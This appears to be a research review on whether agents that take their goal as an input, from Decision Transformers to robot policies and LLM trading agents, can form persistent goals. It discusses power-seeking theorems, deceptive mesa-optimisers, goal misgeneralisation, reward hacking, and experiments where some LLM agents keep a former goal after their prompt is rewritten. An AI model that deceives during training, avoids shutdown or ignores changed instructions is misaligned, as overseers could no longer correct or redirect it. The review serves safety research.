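The agents wrote 2,783 programs that controlled their characters through an existing software library, whereas Pan and SIMA 2 choose individual key presses. The result comes from one run on the Easy setting, but it shows that a short instruction can be enough to direct more than a day of planning, coding and recovery from failure. It does not settle whether an agent that pursues a task for this long has goals of its own.

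Reward plays a different part in each of these systems:

| System | Input when it acts | Where reward enters |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-Game Decision Transformer | A high return | As an input |
| π∗0.6 | A command and a "positive" mark | As the value function's training target, and as an input through the mark |
| ALIGN | A command and a "positive" mark | Not at all |
| Korniak and colleagues' robots | A command | In training, through a critic or a filter for successful attempts |
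| ExToken | A command and a behaviour token | As a training objective |
| Pan | A picture of the goal | Not at all |
| SIMA 2 | An instruction, sometimes with a picture | As a training objective, after imitation |
| Gemini 4 Argon team | One written goal | Not as an input during the run |

Among the newer systems, π∗0.6 is the closest to a return-conditioned agent because it also learns by imitation and receives information about reward as an input. But this input shows how an action compares with what usually happens in the same situation, and a written command selects the task.

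## Can an agent that takes its target as an input have goals of its own?

Every agent described so far receives its aim from outside, as a target return, a demonstration, a picture or a written instruction. That makes the agent easy to redirect, but it doesn't settle whether it has goals of its own, because people use "goal" to mean different things. A Decision Transformer playing Breakout moves its paddle to meet the ball, so it pursues an aim within the episode. If it scores less when a user lowers its target from 90 points to 20, it takes that aim from its input. Both are also true of a thermostat, which works towards a temperature that anyone can change.

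A persistent goal is an aim that keeps steering an agent's behaviour after the prompt or target that produced it has changed. An aim that training has built into the network also counts if it steers the agent regardless of the input.

An agent that ignores a new target may not have a persistent goal. The simulated four-legged robot described earlier kept earning reward after it had collected the requested amount, but its network gave little attention to the target and may have continued the movements it had learned. An agent with a persistent goal of collecting points would look for another way to collect them if its usual way were blocked, even after a user had asked for zero points.

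### Where a persistent goal could be stored

Anything that persists when the input changes must be stored somewhere. It could be in the network's weights, in the context the network is currently processing, or in the outer loop, the program that gives the network its inputs and carries out its actions.

| Place | Multi-Game Decision Transformer | Gato | What changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Patterns from 41 games | Patterns from 604 tasks | Further training |
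| Context | The last four steps of play | Up to 1,024 tokens, plus a memory of earlier results | New observations |
| Outer loop | A rule that favours high returns at every step | A program that puts a demonstration at the start | Someone editing the program |

The Multi-Game Decision Transformer's context is too short to keep a goal for long. An earlier aim can persist only if the screen still shows traces of it, such as the player's position. Gato's context is also short when its observations contain images. Longer memories remove this limit. The Gemini agents that beat Minecraft shared a memory for more than a day, and an old aim in such a memory could keep influencing agents after their instruction changed.

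The outer loop is the most goal-like part of the Multi-Game Decision Transformer. Its rule biases the agent toward high returns in every game, even when no user requests them. But the rule is a few lines of code outside the network, and the agent's actions cannot change it. If a user sets κ, the strength of the rule, to 0, the agent imitates good and bad players alike.

That leaves the weights, which no prompt or target can change. Most of the disagreement is about what training puts there.

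### The case that conditioning avoids persistent goals

A standard trial-and-error method, the policy gradient, changes the weights in proportion to how well an action turned out. A return-conditioned policy learns from every recorded action equally:

policy gradient: change in weights ∝ A · ∇ log π(a | s)

return-conditioned: change in weights ∝ ∇ log π(a | s, R)

Here ∇ log π is the direction of change that makes action a more likely in situation s, A is the advantage and R is the return. In the upper line, the advantage multiplies the change, so training strengthens whatever led to reward. In the lower line, the return is only an input that the network uses as information, so the network can play well or badly with the same weights, depending on the return requested.

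Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that even policy-gradient training does not usually produce an agent that seeks reward for its own sake. If a robot earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens the parts of its network that recognise rubbish and carry it to the bin. It strengthens calculations about reward only if the network was already using them to choose actions. Turner compares this with evolution, which selected for passing on genes but did not produce creatures that care mainly about doing so.

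Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, disputed this in the comments on *Reward is not the optimization target*. He argued that an agent with a good understanding of the world would do better in training by choosing whatever it expects to bring reward than by trying to complete the task, so training should favour the reward-seeking policy. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question prompted by the essay, mentions a similar objection from the writer Gwern, who holds that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Turner later added a note limiting the essay to policy-gradient methods that learn without a model of the environment.

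Both objections apply only when an agent also learns by trial and error, as SIMA 2 does, because training on fixed recordings does not favor policies that would earn more reward.

*Simulators* (janus, 2022) makes a related case for networks that predict text, and uses the Decision Transformer to show that a predictor can outperform the players it learned from. The essay distinguishes the network from the characters it simulates, comparing the network to the laws of physics, which govern people and falling rocks alike without sharing the people's aims. A network trained to predict can simulate agents with any objective, and at any level of skill up to the limit of its own ability. In the Multi-Game Decision Transformer, the target return selects the level of skill.

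Janus also points out that such a network never acts during training. The text it predicts is fixed, so training cannot favour outputs that lead to text that is easier to predict or that prevent a shutdown. The same holds for the Multi-Game Decision Transformer, which trained only on games that other agents had played.

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) turn this idea into a safety plan, which is to build pure predictors and choose carefully what they predict. They think prediction is the easiest objective to train into a network reliably because it is so simple. Their predictor would also be myopic, meaning that it would make each output the best prediction it can, rather than choose early outputs that make later ones easier to predict. It would not seize computers to improve its predictions, unless it was predicting an agent that would do so.

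The game-playing agents violate one of the plan's conditions, that models should predict humans. Hubinger and colleagues call predicting other AI systems highly unsafe because those systems may have harmful aims. The Multi-Game Decision Transformer learned entirely from recordings of AI agents, and Gato learned its control tasks mostly from them. This was harmless in 2022, since a DQN agent can do nothing outside its game. But a model trained the same way on recordings of much more capable agents could copy whatever goals those agents were pursuing.

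Lee and colleagues give a different reason for optimism in a sentence on societal impact, where they suggest that an agent that acts on reward feedback may be easier to align with human values than one that only imitates. Rewards let people express which outcomes they prefer, while a pure imitator reproduces whatever its demonstrators were trying to achieve. Lee and colleagues did not test this idea, and it depends on the score measuring what people want.

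Hubinger and colleagues explain why it might not. A user can condition a predictor only on what its data record, not on the facts behind them. If a camera monitors a diamond, the user can ask for a future in which the camera shows the diamond. Such futures include ones in which a thief has taken the diamond and put a screen showing it in front of the lens. A target return has the same weakness, because it specifies a high recorded score, however the player obtained it.

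### Does asking for high scores amount to a goal?

Expert action inference multiplies the probability of each return by a factor that rises exponentially with the return, which seems to contradict the idea that reward is only information. The program applies this factor only when the trained agent acts, so it cannot put a goal into the weights. But the program applies it at every step, and a system that always favors more points can look much like one with a goal of scoring.

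The formula shows how strong the push is. With κ = 10 and returns from −20 to 100, the factor for a return R is proportional to exp(R/12). Suppose the game has no randomness, the network's predictions are exact, and the program does not cut off unlikely options. The factors from successive steps then combine into a single factor for the whole episode:

P(episode | agent) ∝ P(episode | recordings) · exp(return / 12)

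An extra 12 units of return make an episode about 2.7 times as likely relative to another, and an extra 60 make it about 148 times as likely. But an episode that the recorded players could never have produced still has zero probability, however high its return. The push toward higher returns therefore selects among the ways of playing that the recordings contain.

Real networks generalise, so they also give some probability to play that nobody recorded. A much larger κ would favour such play whenever the network predicted a high return for it, rightly or wrongly. The system would then act more like one that maximises its predicted score.

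With a high target, the agent might even count as what Turner calls a reward optimiser. He defines this purely by behaviour, as an agent that reliably chooses reward without the completed task over the completed task without reward. If some recorded players had earned points through a bug, a high target would favour their play. Since a low target would not, the agent would seek reward only when asked to, and reward would not be a persistent goal.

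Further training could make the pursuit of high returns persistent. Turner thinks an agent would most directly become a reward optimiser if it already chose actions for the sake of reward and training then strengthened this tendency. A return-conditioned network is already partway there, because it has learned which actions go with high returns and users nearly always ask for a high return. If someone then trained it by trial and error, always with a high target, the training would strengthen high-scoring play, with no low targets to keep that play dependent on the request.

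Retraining a network on its own wins, as Douglas and colleagues proposed, can have the same effect. In their card game, a model of the original random players wins 3/8 of its games if nobody asks it to win. Enough rounds of retraining on wins build winning play into the weights, so the model wins almost every game without being asked, and asking for a win makes hardly any difference. Keeping the losses in the data, with labels, would let the model go on learning what to do when a user asks it to lose.

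Douglas and colleagues note that retraining models on their own outputs is central to many methods for turning language models into assistants. They present their work as a basis for understanding how systems built on predictors become able to optimise for a goal.

### Predicting players who have goals

A network that predicts skilled players' actions may need to represent what the players are trying to do. The Multi-Game Decision Transformer learned from thousands of versions of DQN, all trained to increase their scores. An internal estimate of what earns points could help it predict all of them.

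A network can represent an aim without having it, just as a detective can work out a thief's plan without wanting to steal. But these networks produce actions, which can have the same effects as those of the agents they imitate. *Simulators* acknowledges this, citing an argument that a predictor's outputs can be as deadly as a hostile agent's even if the predictor doesn't care about their consequences.

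The concern applies differently to the two agents from 2022. A low target can make the Multi-Game Decision Transformer play poorly, but Gato has no input for requesting a bad performance. A prompt can change Gato's task without removing its tendency to do the task well, so if either network had a standing aim in its weights, it would more likely be Gato. But doing each task well is not a single aim, because stacking blocks and winning at Boxing have no result in common, and Gato's training gave it no reason to prefer one task to the other.

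### The same behaviour under most targets

An agent can behave in the same way under most targets without having a persistent goal. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) prove a general version of this in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. They call a decision-making procedure retargetable if changing its settings can move it from one kind of outcome to another.

In the Pac-Man example, going left leads to a ghost and death, while going right leads to a cherry or an apple. The values 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways. Four of them give a fruit the highest value, so an agent that always picks the highest-valued outcome stays alive under two-thirds of the assignments.

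The theorem extends this count to cases where each assignment that leads to death can be rearranged into n assignments that lead to survival, with no overlaps. At least n times as many assignments then favour survival as favour death. In the example, n is 2. Turner and Tadepalli describe staying alive as a form of power-seeking, because it keeps more options open.

Similar results hold for agents that don't maximise, including those that pick the worst outcome, choose better outcomes only somewhat more often, or accept anything above a threshold. With a threshold of 3 in the Pac-Man example, two of the six assignments guarantee survival, and the other four give the agent an even chance of surviving.

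A target return can have a similar effect. Suppose a player who runs straight into the ghost never earns more than 5 points, and a user can ask for any whole number from 0 to 100. Dying at once is compatible with only six of the 101 targets, so an agent that follows its target avoids the ghost under the other 95. Asking for 0 would show that the agent has no persistent goal of staying alive, though an observer who saw only higher targets might conclude that it does.

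However, the theorem does not apply directly to the Multi-Game Decision Transformer. Its main results for different kinds of agent assume that choices depend only on the options' values, so that swapping two values swaps the choices. The choices of a conditioned predictor like this one also depend on how often the recorded players took each option.

Turner and Tadepalli give an example of an agent that cannot be retargeted. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari adventure game, DQN explores too little to learn how to leave the first room, whatever rewards they assign to the items beyond it. A network trained only on recordings of DQN playing that game would have no examples of leaving, so a higher target return would be unlikely to make it leave. Methods that explore more widely are easier to retarget, and their recordings would give an imitator more varied behavior to learn from.

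Turner and Tadepalli's results imply that making an agent easy to redirect does not protect against it seeking power. Once it had learned how, an agent with no persistent goal could still gather resources or avoid shutdown under most of the targets people gave it. Turner and Tadepalli say their results do not prove that people will build AI agents that seek power over the world.

### A goal that arises inside a predictor

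Training a network only to predict could give it an internal objective. No predictor can model everything in equal detail, so Hubinger and colleagues expect competent predictors to plan how they use limited resources such as attention. That would make them mesa-optimisers, a term that Hubinger and four co-authors used in 2019 for trained networks that search for ways to achieve an objective. Any loss could favour such a network if internal search helped to reduce that loss, so training with reward is not necessary.

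The agent's objective could be prediction, which would be fairly harmless. Most other goals would sometimes make its predictions worse, and training would then weaken those goals. Hubinger and colleagues think the main exception in highly capable models is a deceptive agent, which predicts well during training because this helps it pursue a different goal later.

The Multi-Game Decision Transformer is a poor candidate for deception, because a deceptive agent would have to represent the fact that it is in training, and this network receives only four small greyscale game images at a time, with the accompanying returns, actions and rewards. It may just be a loose collection of rules of thumb. Hubinger and colleagues rule that out only for models that can match humans on a wide range of tasks. Gato was trained partly on text, but its grasp of language was weak.

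The argument is stronger for newer agents. SIMA 2 starts from a large language model, which can represent facts about AI training, and then learns by trial and error. Hubinger and colleagues are unsure when a language model remains a predictor after reinforcement learning from human feedback. If it does not, their methods for keeping predictors safe no longer apply.

### Asking for less than the maximum

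A user could try to avoid extreme behaviour by asking for a middling return. In 2016 Jessica Taylor proposed a related idea called quantilization. A quantilizer starts from a range of ordinary actions, ranks them by expected value, and picks one at random from the best fraction q. With 1,000 equally common actions and q = 0.1, it picks one of the best 100.

This limits how much more likely any action can become:

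P(a | quantilizer) ≤ P(a | ordinary behaviour) / q

With q = 0.1, an action that normally occurs once in a million choices occurs at most once in 100,000, so disasters that are rare enough in ordinary behaviour remain rare.

Return-conditioning has a similar limit. In the formula given earlier for a return-conditioned policy, the recorded probability of an action is multiplied by P(g | s, a) / P(g | s), where g is the target return. The upper probability is at most 1, so:

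π(a | s, g) ≤ β(a | s) / P(g | s)

Here, q is the probability of reaching the target. If 10% of recorded episodes reach it, no action becomes more than ten times as likely, but if only one in a million does, an action could become a million times as likely. A common target is therefore safer than a rare one, as long as the network's predictions are accurate.

Expert action inference has no fixed q. In the invented example with returns of 20, 60 and 100, it made a return of 100 about 176 times as likely as the network had predicted. No action's probability could rise by more than that factor, which corresponds to a q of about 0.6%.

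A middling target still differs from quantilization in what it selects. A quantilizer ranks actions by expected value, so it doesn't favor a gamble that happened to pay off once, and it never ranks an action lower for being too good. With a target of 50, a score of 80 is a miss, so the agent can produce excellent play followed by a blunder as readily as steady, average play. If it collects its 50 points early, it has to stop scoring, and the recordings may contain few examples of that other than players who soon lost their last life.

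Neither approach removes the tendency that Turner and Tadepalli describe. They prove that it holds for quantilizers that start from equally likely options. Quantilization limits how unusual an agent's actions can be, but staying alive is not unusual. Its protection also depends on ordinary actions being safe. Ordinary actions in recordings of Atari games are safe, but those in recordings of capable agents with access to real systems might not be.

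### Did Gato point to one agent or to many services?

When Gato appeared in 2022, readers disagreed about whether one network for 604 tasks brought a single all-purpose agent closer. The alternative they had in mind was comprehensive AI services, which Drexler (2019) proposed in *Reframing Superintelligence*. Drexler objected that studies of superintelligence usually imagine a rational mind pursuing its own ends. In the proposal, general ability comes instead from an expanding set of systems that perform tasks for people. These systems can act as agents but don't have to, according to the forum reference page *Comprehensive AI Services*.

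In an online discussion of Gato, one commenter thought the results were slight evidence that AI would develop as specialized services rather than a single general agent, which would mean a lower risk of catastrophe. Gato was generally no better than specialist agents, and training on text did not seem to help it with images. The commenter had not studied the paper in detail and still considered a single general agent much more likely in the long run.

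Another commenter saw the same results as strong evidence for a single general agent. Even a small network had learned hundreds of tasks without the failures seen in earlier attempts, and the commenter expected larger networks to overtake specialists and learn new tasks quickly. In a separate discussion, a participant pointed out that people could also fine-tune and shrink a general network into a specialist whenever a task became common enough to justify doing so.

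The second commenter was right that general networks would become much more capable. But specialisation persists, because developers now often build specialists from general models. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (Barnett, 2023) argues that Drexler's report missed this possibility. In Barnett's reading, the report suggested that developers would train a separate model from scratch for each task. With foundation models, developers instead train one large network and adapt it to many uses.

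One network can therefore provide many separate services. A company can run thousands of copies that share only their weights, each with its own prompt and an otherwise empty context. This generality does not create a persistent goal, but it does affect how far one would spread. A goal in the shared weights would be present in every copy, whatever task its prompt described, whereas if each service had its own network, the goal would affect only that service.

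## What do experiments show about goals that outlast the prompt?

Experimenters can test for a persistent goal by changing an agent's target or prompt partway through an episode and checking whether its behaviour changes to match. They can also ask for a low score, which an agent that always aims to collect points would fail to deliver. A third test is to separate two goals that always coincided in training, such as reaching a coin and reaching the place where the coin always was.

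An agent can also fail such a test because it neglects its target, like the robot that Tanaka and colleagues studied, or because it has not learned to do anything else from its current position.

Neither Lee and colleagues nor Reed and colleagues presented an experiment as a test of whether goals outlast the prompt, and no published study seems to have run such a test on a return-conditioned model that plays many games. The nearest evidence comes from other multi-task agents, agents trained on one game, and very small Decision Transformers.

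### Changing the goal partway through

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (DeepMind, 2021) tested how a multi-task agent handles a change of goal partway through an episode. The agent learned by trial and error in simulated 3D worlds and received its goal as an input, such as putting a black pyramid on an orange floor. The goal never changed during a training episode. In the test, the agent had one goal for half the length of a normal episode, then a different goal for the length of a full one. Over 500 tasks, it scored almost exactly as well on the new goal as it did when the researchers also reset its memory at the switch.

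The old goal therefore had no visible effect on the agent once the input changed, even though reward had shaped its weights. But each goal had only one condition, and the other players did nothing. The test also could not have detected an aim that the agent had under every goal, because resetting its memory would not remove it.

Robots that follow written instructions have more trouble. *DeRail* (2026) tested five robot policies by changing the instruction during a simulated task. The table shows how often each policy completed the new task.

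| Policy | Switch at step 10 | Step 15 | Step 20 | Step 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 41.1% | 22.2% | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| π0 | 72.2% | 32.2% | 30.0% | 13.3% |
| π0.5 | 90.0% | 73.3% | 52.2% | 34.4% |
| Fast-WAM | 82.2% | 56.7% | 33.3% | 20.0% |
| LingBot-VA | 94.4% | 82.2% | 67.8% | 58.9% |

At each switch, the researchers cleared the stored context and discarded the policy's planned actions, so the old instruction was no longer in the system. They attribute the failures mainly to what the camera shows. In the demonstrations, a gripper close to a bowl almost always goes on to grasp it, so the policy continues the movement. Even a policy fine-tuned on the instruction "remain still" often kept grasping when its gripper was near an object. The robots also sometimes drifted towards a task that neither instruction mentioned, which would not happen if they were simply still following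 the first instruction.

The proposed remedy compares the action the policy chooses under the new instruction with the one it would choose under the instruction for an interfering task, and exaggerates the difference:

corrected action = a_new + (λ / d) · (a_new − a_other)

Here d is the gripper's average distance from the nearest points on the demonstrated paths for the interfering task, and λ sets the strength of the correction. If several tasks interfere, the program adds up their corrections. On a second set of tasks, with switches between steps 15 and 21, the correction raised π0.5's success rate from 5.8% to 54.6% without retraining. The new instruction must have been affecting the policy's actions, though too weakly, because if the policy had ignored its instructions entirely, the two actions would have been the same and the correction would have had no effect.

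A familiar scene can outweigh the instruction from the start of an episode. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) kept each scene the same but changed the instruction to name a different object that the robot could see and reach. In simulation, π0.5 went for the original object in 86.5% of trials and the named one in 13.0%. Three other policies went for the original object in more than 96% of trials. Simple classifiers could still accurately identify the newly named object from the policies' internal signals.

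*APT* (2026) explains how imitation can lead to this. Write v for the camera image, ℓ for the instruction, a for the action and H for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Then:

H(a | v) − H(a | v, ℓ) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

The left side measures how much the instruction helps predict the action. It cannot exceed the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the scene. If two tasks are equally common in a scene, this limit is about 0.69, but it falls to about 0.06 if one of them occurs 99% of the time. A policy that ignores the instruction then has almost as low a training loss as one that uses it, and *APT* argues that training favours the simpler policy. In *LangForce* (2026), a robot model trained without instructions succeeded in 44.6% of trials across 24 tasks, compared with 47.8% for one trained with them. The same inequality applies to target returns and helps explain why a network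 can ignore them.

Instructions matter more when the scene alone doesn't determine the task. Jiang and colleagues also replaced whole instructions with random sentences. π0.5's success rate fell from 98.2% to 64.9% on tasks where the scene largely determines which object to pick up, and from 98.0% to 11.7% on tasks that share a scene. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) cites further evidence that π0.5 can respond to language. Replacing the model's internal signals for one instruction with those for another task sent the arm to the other task's object.

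These robots have habits that persist when the instruction changes, but the habits depend on the scene. Blocking a robot's usual path to the old object would test whether it also has a goal.

### Separating aims that always coincided

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents by trial and error on CoinRun, a game in which the player avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was worth 10 points and always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Unlike the reward hacking in Pantograph's Minecraft model, this behaviour scores badly even by the stated objective.

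The same thing happened in other games. An agent that had learned to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Another, which had learned to reach a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. A third was trained in mazes where keys were scarce and earned points only for opening chests. When keys were plentiful, it went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chest, although it needed only half.

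The number of coins collected can hide this failure, because an agent may run into a coin on its way to the end. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent collected the relocated coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent did so in 55.50%. The paper suggests the standard agent may have done slightly better because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

More varied training helps. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the failure by placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), varying the coin's position within the last 20% of the level was enough. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) favours training levels with high regret, where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score, so the agent trains more on rare levels that separate the two aims. In simple grid worlds, agents trained this way were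 less prone to goal misgeneralisation than agents trained on randomly chosen levels, though they did not always reach the solution for which the paper proves a guarantee.

An agent's value estimates may not reveal what it is pursuing. The CoinRun agent has one part that chooses actions and another, the critic, that predicts reward. The critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got that far. Its actions fitted an aim of moving right rather than one of reaching the wall, as the critic's values would suggest.

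### Could a return-conditioned model inherit the confusion?

Suppose someone trains a return-conditioned model on recordings of the CoinRun agent in its original levels. Before the agent reaches the coin, the remaining return is 10 in successful episodes and 0 in failed ones. For a target of 10, the network could learn to move towards the coin or to move right. Because the coin is always on the right, both rules could predict the recorded actions equally well, and the loss −log P(a | s, 10) would be the same for both.

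If the network learns to move right rather than to reach the coin, it will go past a relocated coin when given a target return of 10. It would have learned this mistake through prediction alone, without ever maximising reward. A target of 0 would not reveal the mistake, because the recorded players who earned 0 died or got stuck, and the model would imitate them whichever rule it had learned.

Training on recordings from levels with relocated coins might correct the confusion, even if the recorded agent always ignored the coin. Episodes in which it happened to touch the coin would have a return of 10, and the others 0. A high target return would then favour the actions that led to the coin, whereas plain cloning would learn to ignore the coin too. This would work only if the recordings contained enough accidental collisions to learn the route from. Both predictions follow from how the training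 works, but no published experiment seems to have tested them on a Decision Transformer.

### What remains inside the network when the target changes?

In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent Simulator*, Joseph Bloom (2023) examined how a very small Decision Transformer uses its target return. The agent must reach a green square while avoiding obstacles that move at random. It earns up to 1 point for reaching the square, less if it takes longer, and loses 1 point for hitting a wall or an obstacle.

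The agent passed the low-score test at three key targets. When asked for −1, it avoided the green square and reliably failed. When asked for 0, it usually survived and avoided the square. When asked for about 0.9, it usually reached the square.

The network has one layer, with two attention heads that move information between tokens and an MLP that processes the result. It receives only the current view and the target. Bloom replaced each part's output with its average output, one part at a time, and then measured how likely the agent was to move forward.

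| Part disabled | Target | What is ahead | Chance of moving forward before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 0 | −1 | Green square, approached from above | About 0% | 48% |
| Head 1 | 0.9 | Obstacle | About 0% | 90% |
| MLP | −1 | Green square, approached from the left | About 0% | 88% |

Head 0 and the MLP therefore help keep the agent away from the green square when the target is low. Head 1 keeps it from hitting obstacles when the target is higher.

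The view also affects the action directly, through a path that the target cannot change. Bloom estimated how strongly this path favours moving forward over turning right, depending on the square immediately ahead. The estimates were +1.42 for the green square, +0.27 for an empty square, +0.14 for an obstacle and −3.17 for a wall. The weights therefore contain a weak tendency to move towards the green square, which the other parts of the model outweigh when the target is low.

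This pull is the closest thing in the experiment to a built-in aim, but it may be largely due to how the program numbers objects. The program encodes obstacles as 6 and the green square as 8, so the same weight produces a stronger push for the square. The agent also avoids walls whatever return is requested, even though hitting one would satisfy a request for −1. Bloom attributes this partly to the high number for the walls' colour. Bloom describes the analysis as a proof of concept, and such a simple network is weak evidence about larger ones.

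A follow-up, *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT*, studied an agent that sees a key or a ball, then walks down a corridor to choose between a key and a ball. The researchers found a pattern in the network's internal signals that represents the first object, and reversing it often reversed the agent's choice. The agent used this information differently depending on its target, mostly choosing the matching object when the target was high and the other one when it was 0. The post does not identify which circuits read the target and leaves that to later work.

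In models with a longer context, earlier targets stay in the context after a user changes the target. *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* (2026) argues that the model does not need them, because successive returns differ only by the reward just received, which adds nothing useful to the recorded observations and actions. An experimenter could therefore remove the old targets before testing a new one, although the actions taken to meet them would remain.

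### Quality labels in language models

Language models can learn from a simpler kind of return. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, scored each sentence or line of the training text and put a "good" marker before it if the score reached a threshold, or a "bad" marker if it did not. The model then generated text starting from the "good" marker. Douglas and colleagues cite this method, called conditional training, as a successful way to steer language models.

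Like return-conditioning, the method keeps the weak examples in the training data. The model therefore also learns to produce bad text after a "bad" marker, and its tendency to produce good text depends on the input.

Adding the markers to an already trained model was harder. Korbak and colleagues found that the model's text quality and general ability both dropped noticeably during the first 100 million tokens of further training. The later ALIGN experiments with robots showed that such labels can also have too little effect.

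### Old goals in a long context

Language-model agents can also follow an old goal after their prompt changes, because their context still contains their earlier actions. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike et al., 2025) tested this in a simulated stock-trading task where agents had to pursue a temporary goal and then return to their main one. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet avoided substantial drift, even after 64 steps on the temporary goal.

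Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested newer models and changed the prompt itself. Each agent spent 15 steps trying to maximise profit. The researchers then rewrote the original prompt so that the goal was to minimise emissions, without sending a message about the change, and ran ten more steps. They measured drift from a goal as:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 · (money in stocks that fit the goal − money in stocks that do not) / total money

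An agent with 80% of its money in stocks that fit the goal has a drift of 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.2. Menon and colleagues counted an agent as having switched if its drift from the profit goal averaged above 0.8 over the last ten steps.

GPT and Gemini 2.5 Flash models reliably switched to the new goal, while Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept the old goal. The version of Sonnet that reasons before acting usually switched. Almost every agent followed one goal or the other completely.

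This behaviour outlasts the prompt, but it could come from continuing a pattern in the context. Another of their experiments supports this explanation. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash kept to their assigned goal when they started a simulation themselves, but when they took over from a weaker model that had already drifted, they often continued its behaviour despite their own prompt. Repeating the prompt change with an empty context would show whether any of the old goal was in the weights. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

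### Measuring goal-directedness

Researchers have also tried to measure how far an agent acts in pursuit of a goal. Langosco and colleagues compared two explanations of a path τ:

P(τ | agent) = Σ over rewards R of P(R) · P(τ | agent pursuing R)

P(τ | device) = Σ over devices d of P(d) · P(τ | device d)

A "device" here is a policy that follows a rule without pursuing a reward. In a small grid world, the method gave a probability of more than 99.9% that a player who kept returning to the goal's old location was an agent. For a player who had memorised one route and got stuck elsewhere, the probability was about 7%. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. The method also does not show whether the goal depends on an input, since a Decision Transformer skilfully following a high target could also count as an agent.

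*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviews more recent measures of goal-directedness. MacDermott and colleagues (2024) measured how well assuming a goal predicts an agent's behaviour. Everitt and colleagues (2025) accounted for the agent's abilities, to avoid mistaking a lack of skill for a lack of purpose. They found that a language model's goal-directedness is distinct from its performance and carries over between tasks. Critics doubt that behaviour alone can identify a goal, especially when the agent's picture of the world is inaccurate.

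Arghal and colleagues examined both the internal signals and the behaviour of GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI. They asked it to move through a grid to a goal square. When the route required a key to open a door, the model succeeded every time. When they removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves went towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs.

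The researchers could use the network's signals to recover several planned moves and a rough map that included the goal's location. The agent's actions broadly matched this information. These findings show that the model represents the goal given in its prompt and plans towards it. The agent may have been drawn to the key because of a learned association or because the prompt explained what keys and doors do. The study did not change the prompt's goal midway, which would have tested persistence more directly.

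### Does retraining make the aim independent of the input?

Retraining a model on its own successes could in theory make it play to win without being asked. Douglas and colleagues' tic-tac-toe experiment offers some evidence, because they also tested the model without asking it to win. As before, a draw counts as half a win, and the model always moved first in the retraining games.

| Version of the model | First, no request | First, asked to win | Second, no request | Second, asked to win |
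|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.573 | 0.713 | 0.333 | 0.615 |
| Retrained once | 0.725 | 0.823 | 0.328 | 0.678 |
| Retrained twice | 0.768 | 0.833 | 0.318 | 0.683 |

In this small experiment, retraining made the model's play less dependent on being asked to win only in the role it had practised, which was moving first. In that role, the benefit of asking fell from 0.14 to about 0.07, because much of the improvement appeared even without the request. When the model moved second, the benefit rose from 0.28 to about 0.37, because its play improved only when it was asked to win.

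However, a smaller benefit from asking for a win does not show that the retrained model has a goal of winning. It may have learned to play better by default and still be able to lose on request. Asking it to lose would test this.

Retraining can also make behaviour depend more on the input. *DeRail* fine-tuned robot policies on successful attempts in which the instruction changed partway through and the paper's correction method steered the robot. Given the same camera image, the retrained policy chose actions that differed more between instructions. It also coped better when the instruction changed later in an attempt than it had in training, and it outperformed a policy retrained on the same number of successes without the correction. Unlike the tic-tac-toe games, in which the model was always asked to win, these attempts gave the policy practice at abandoning one task for another.
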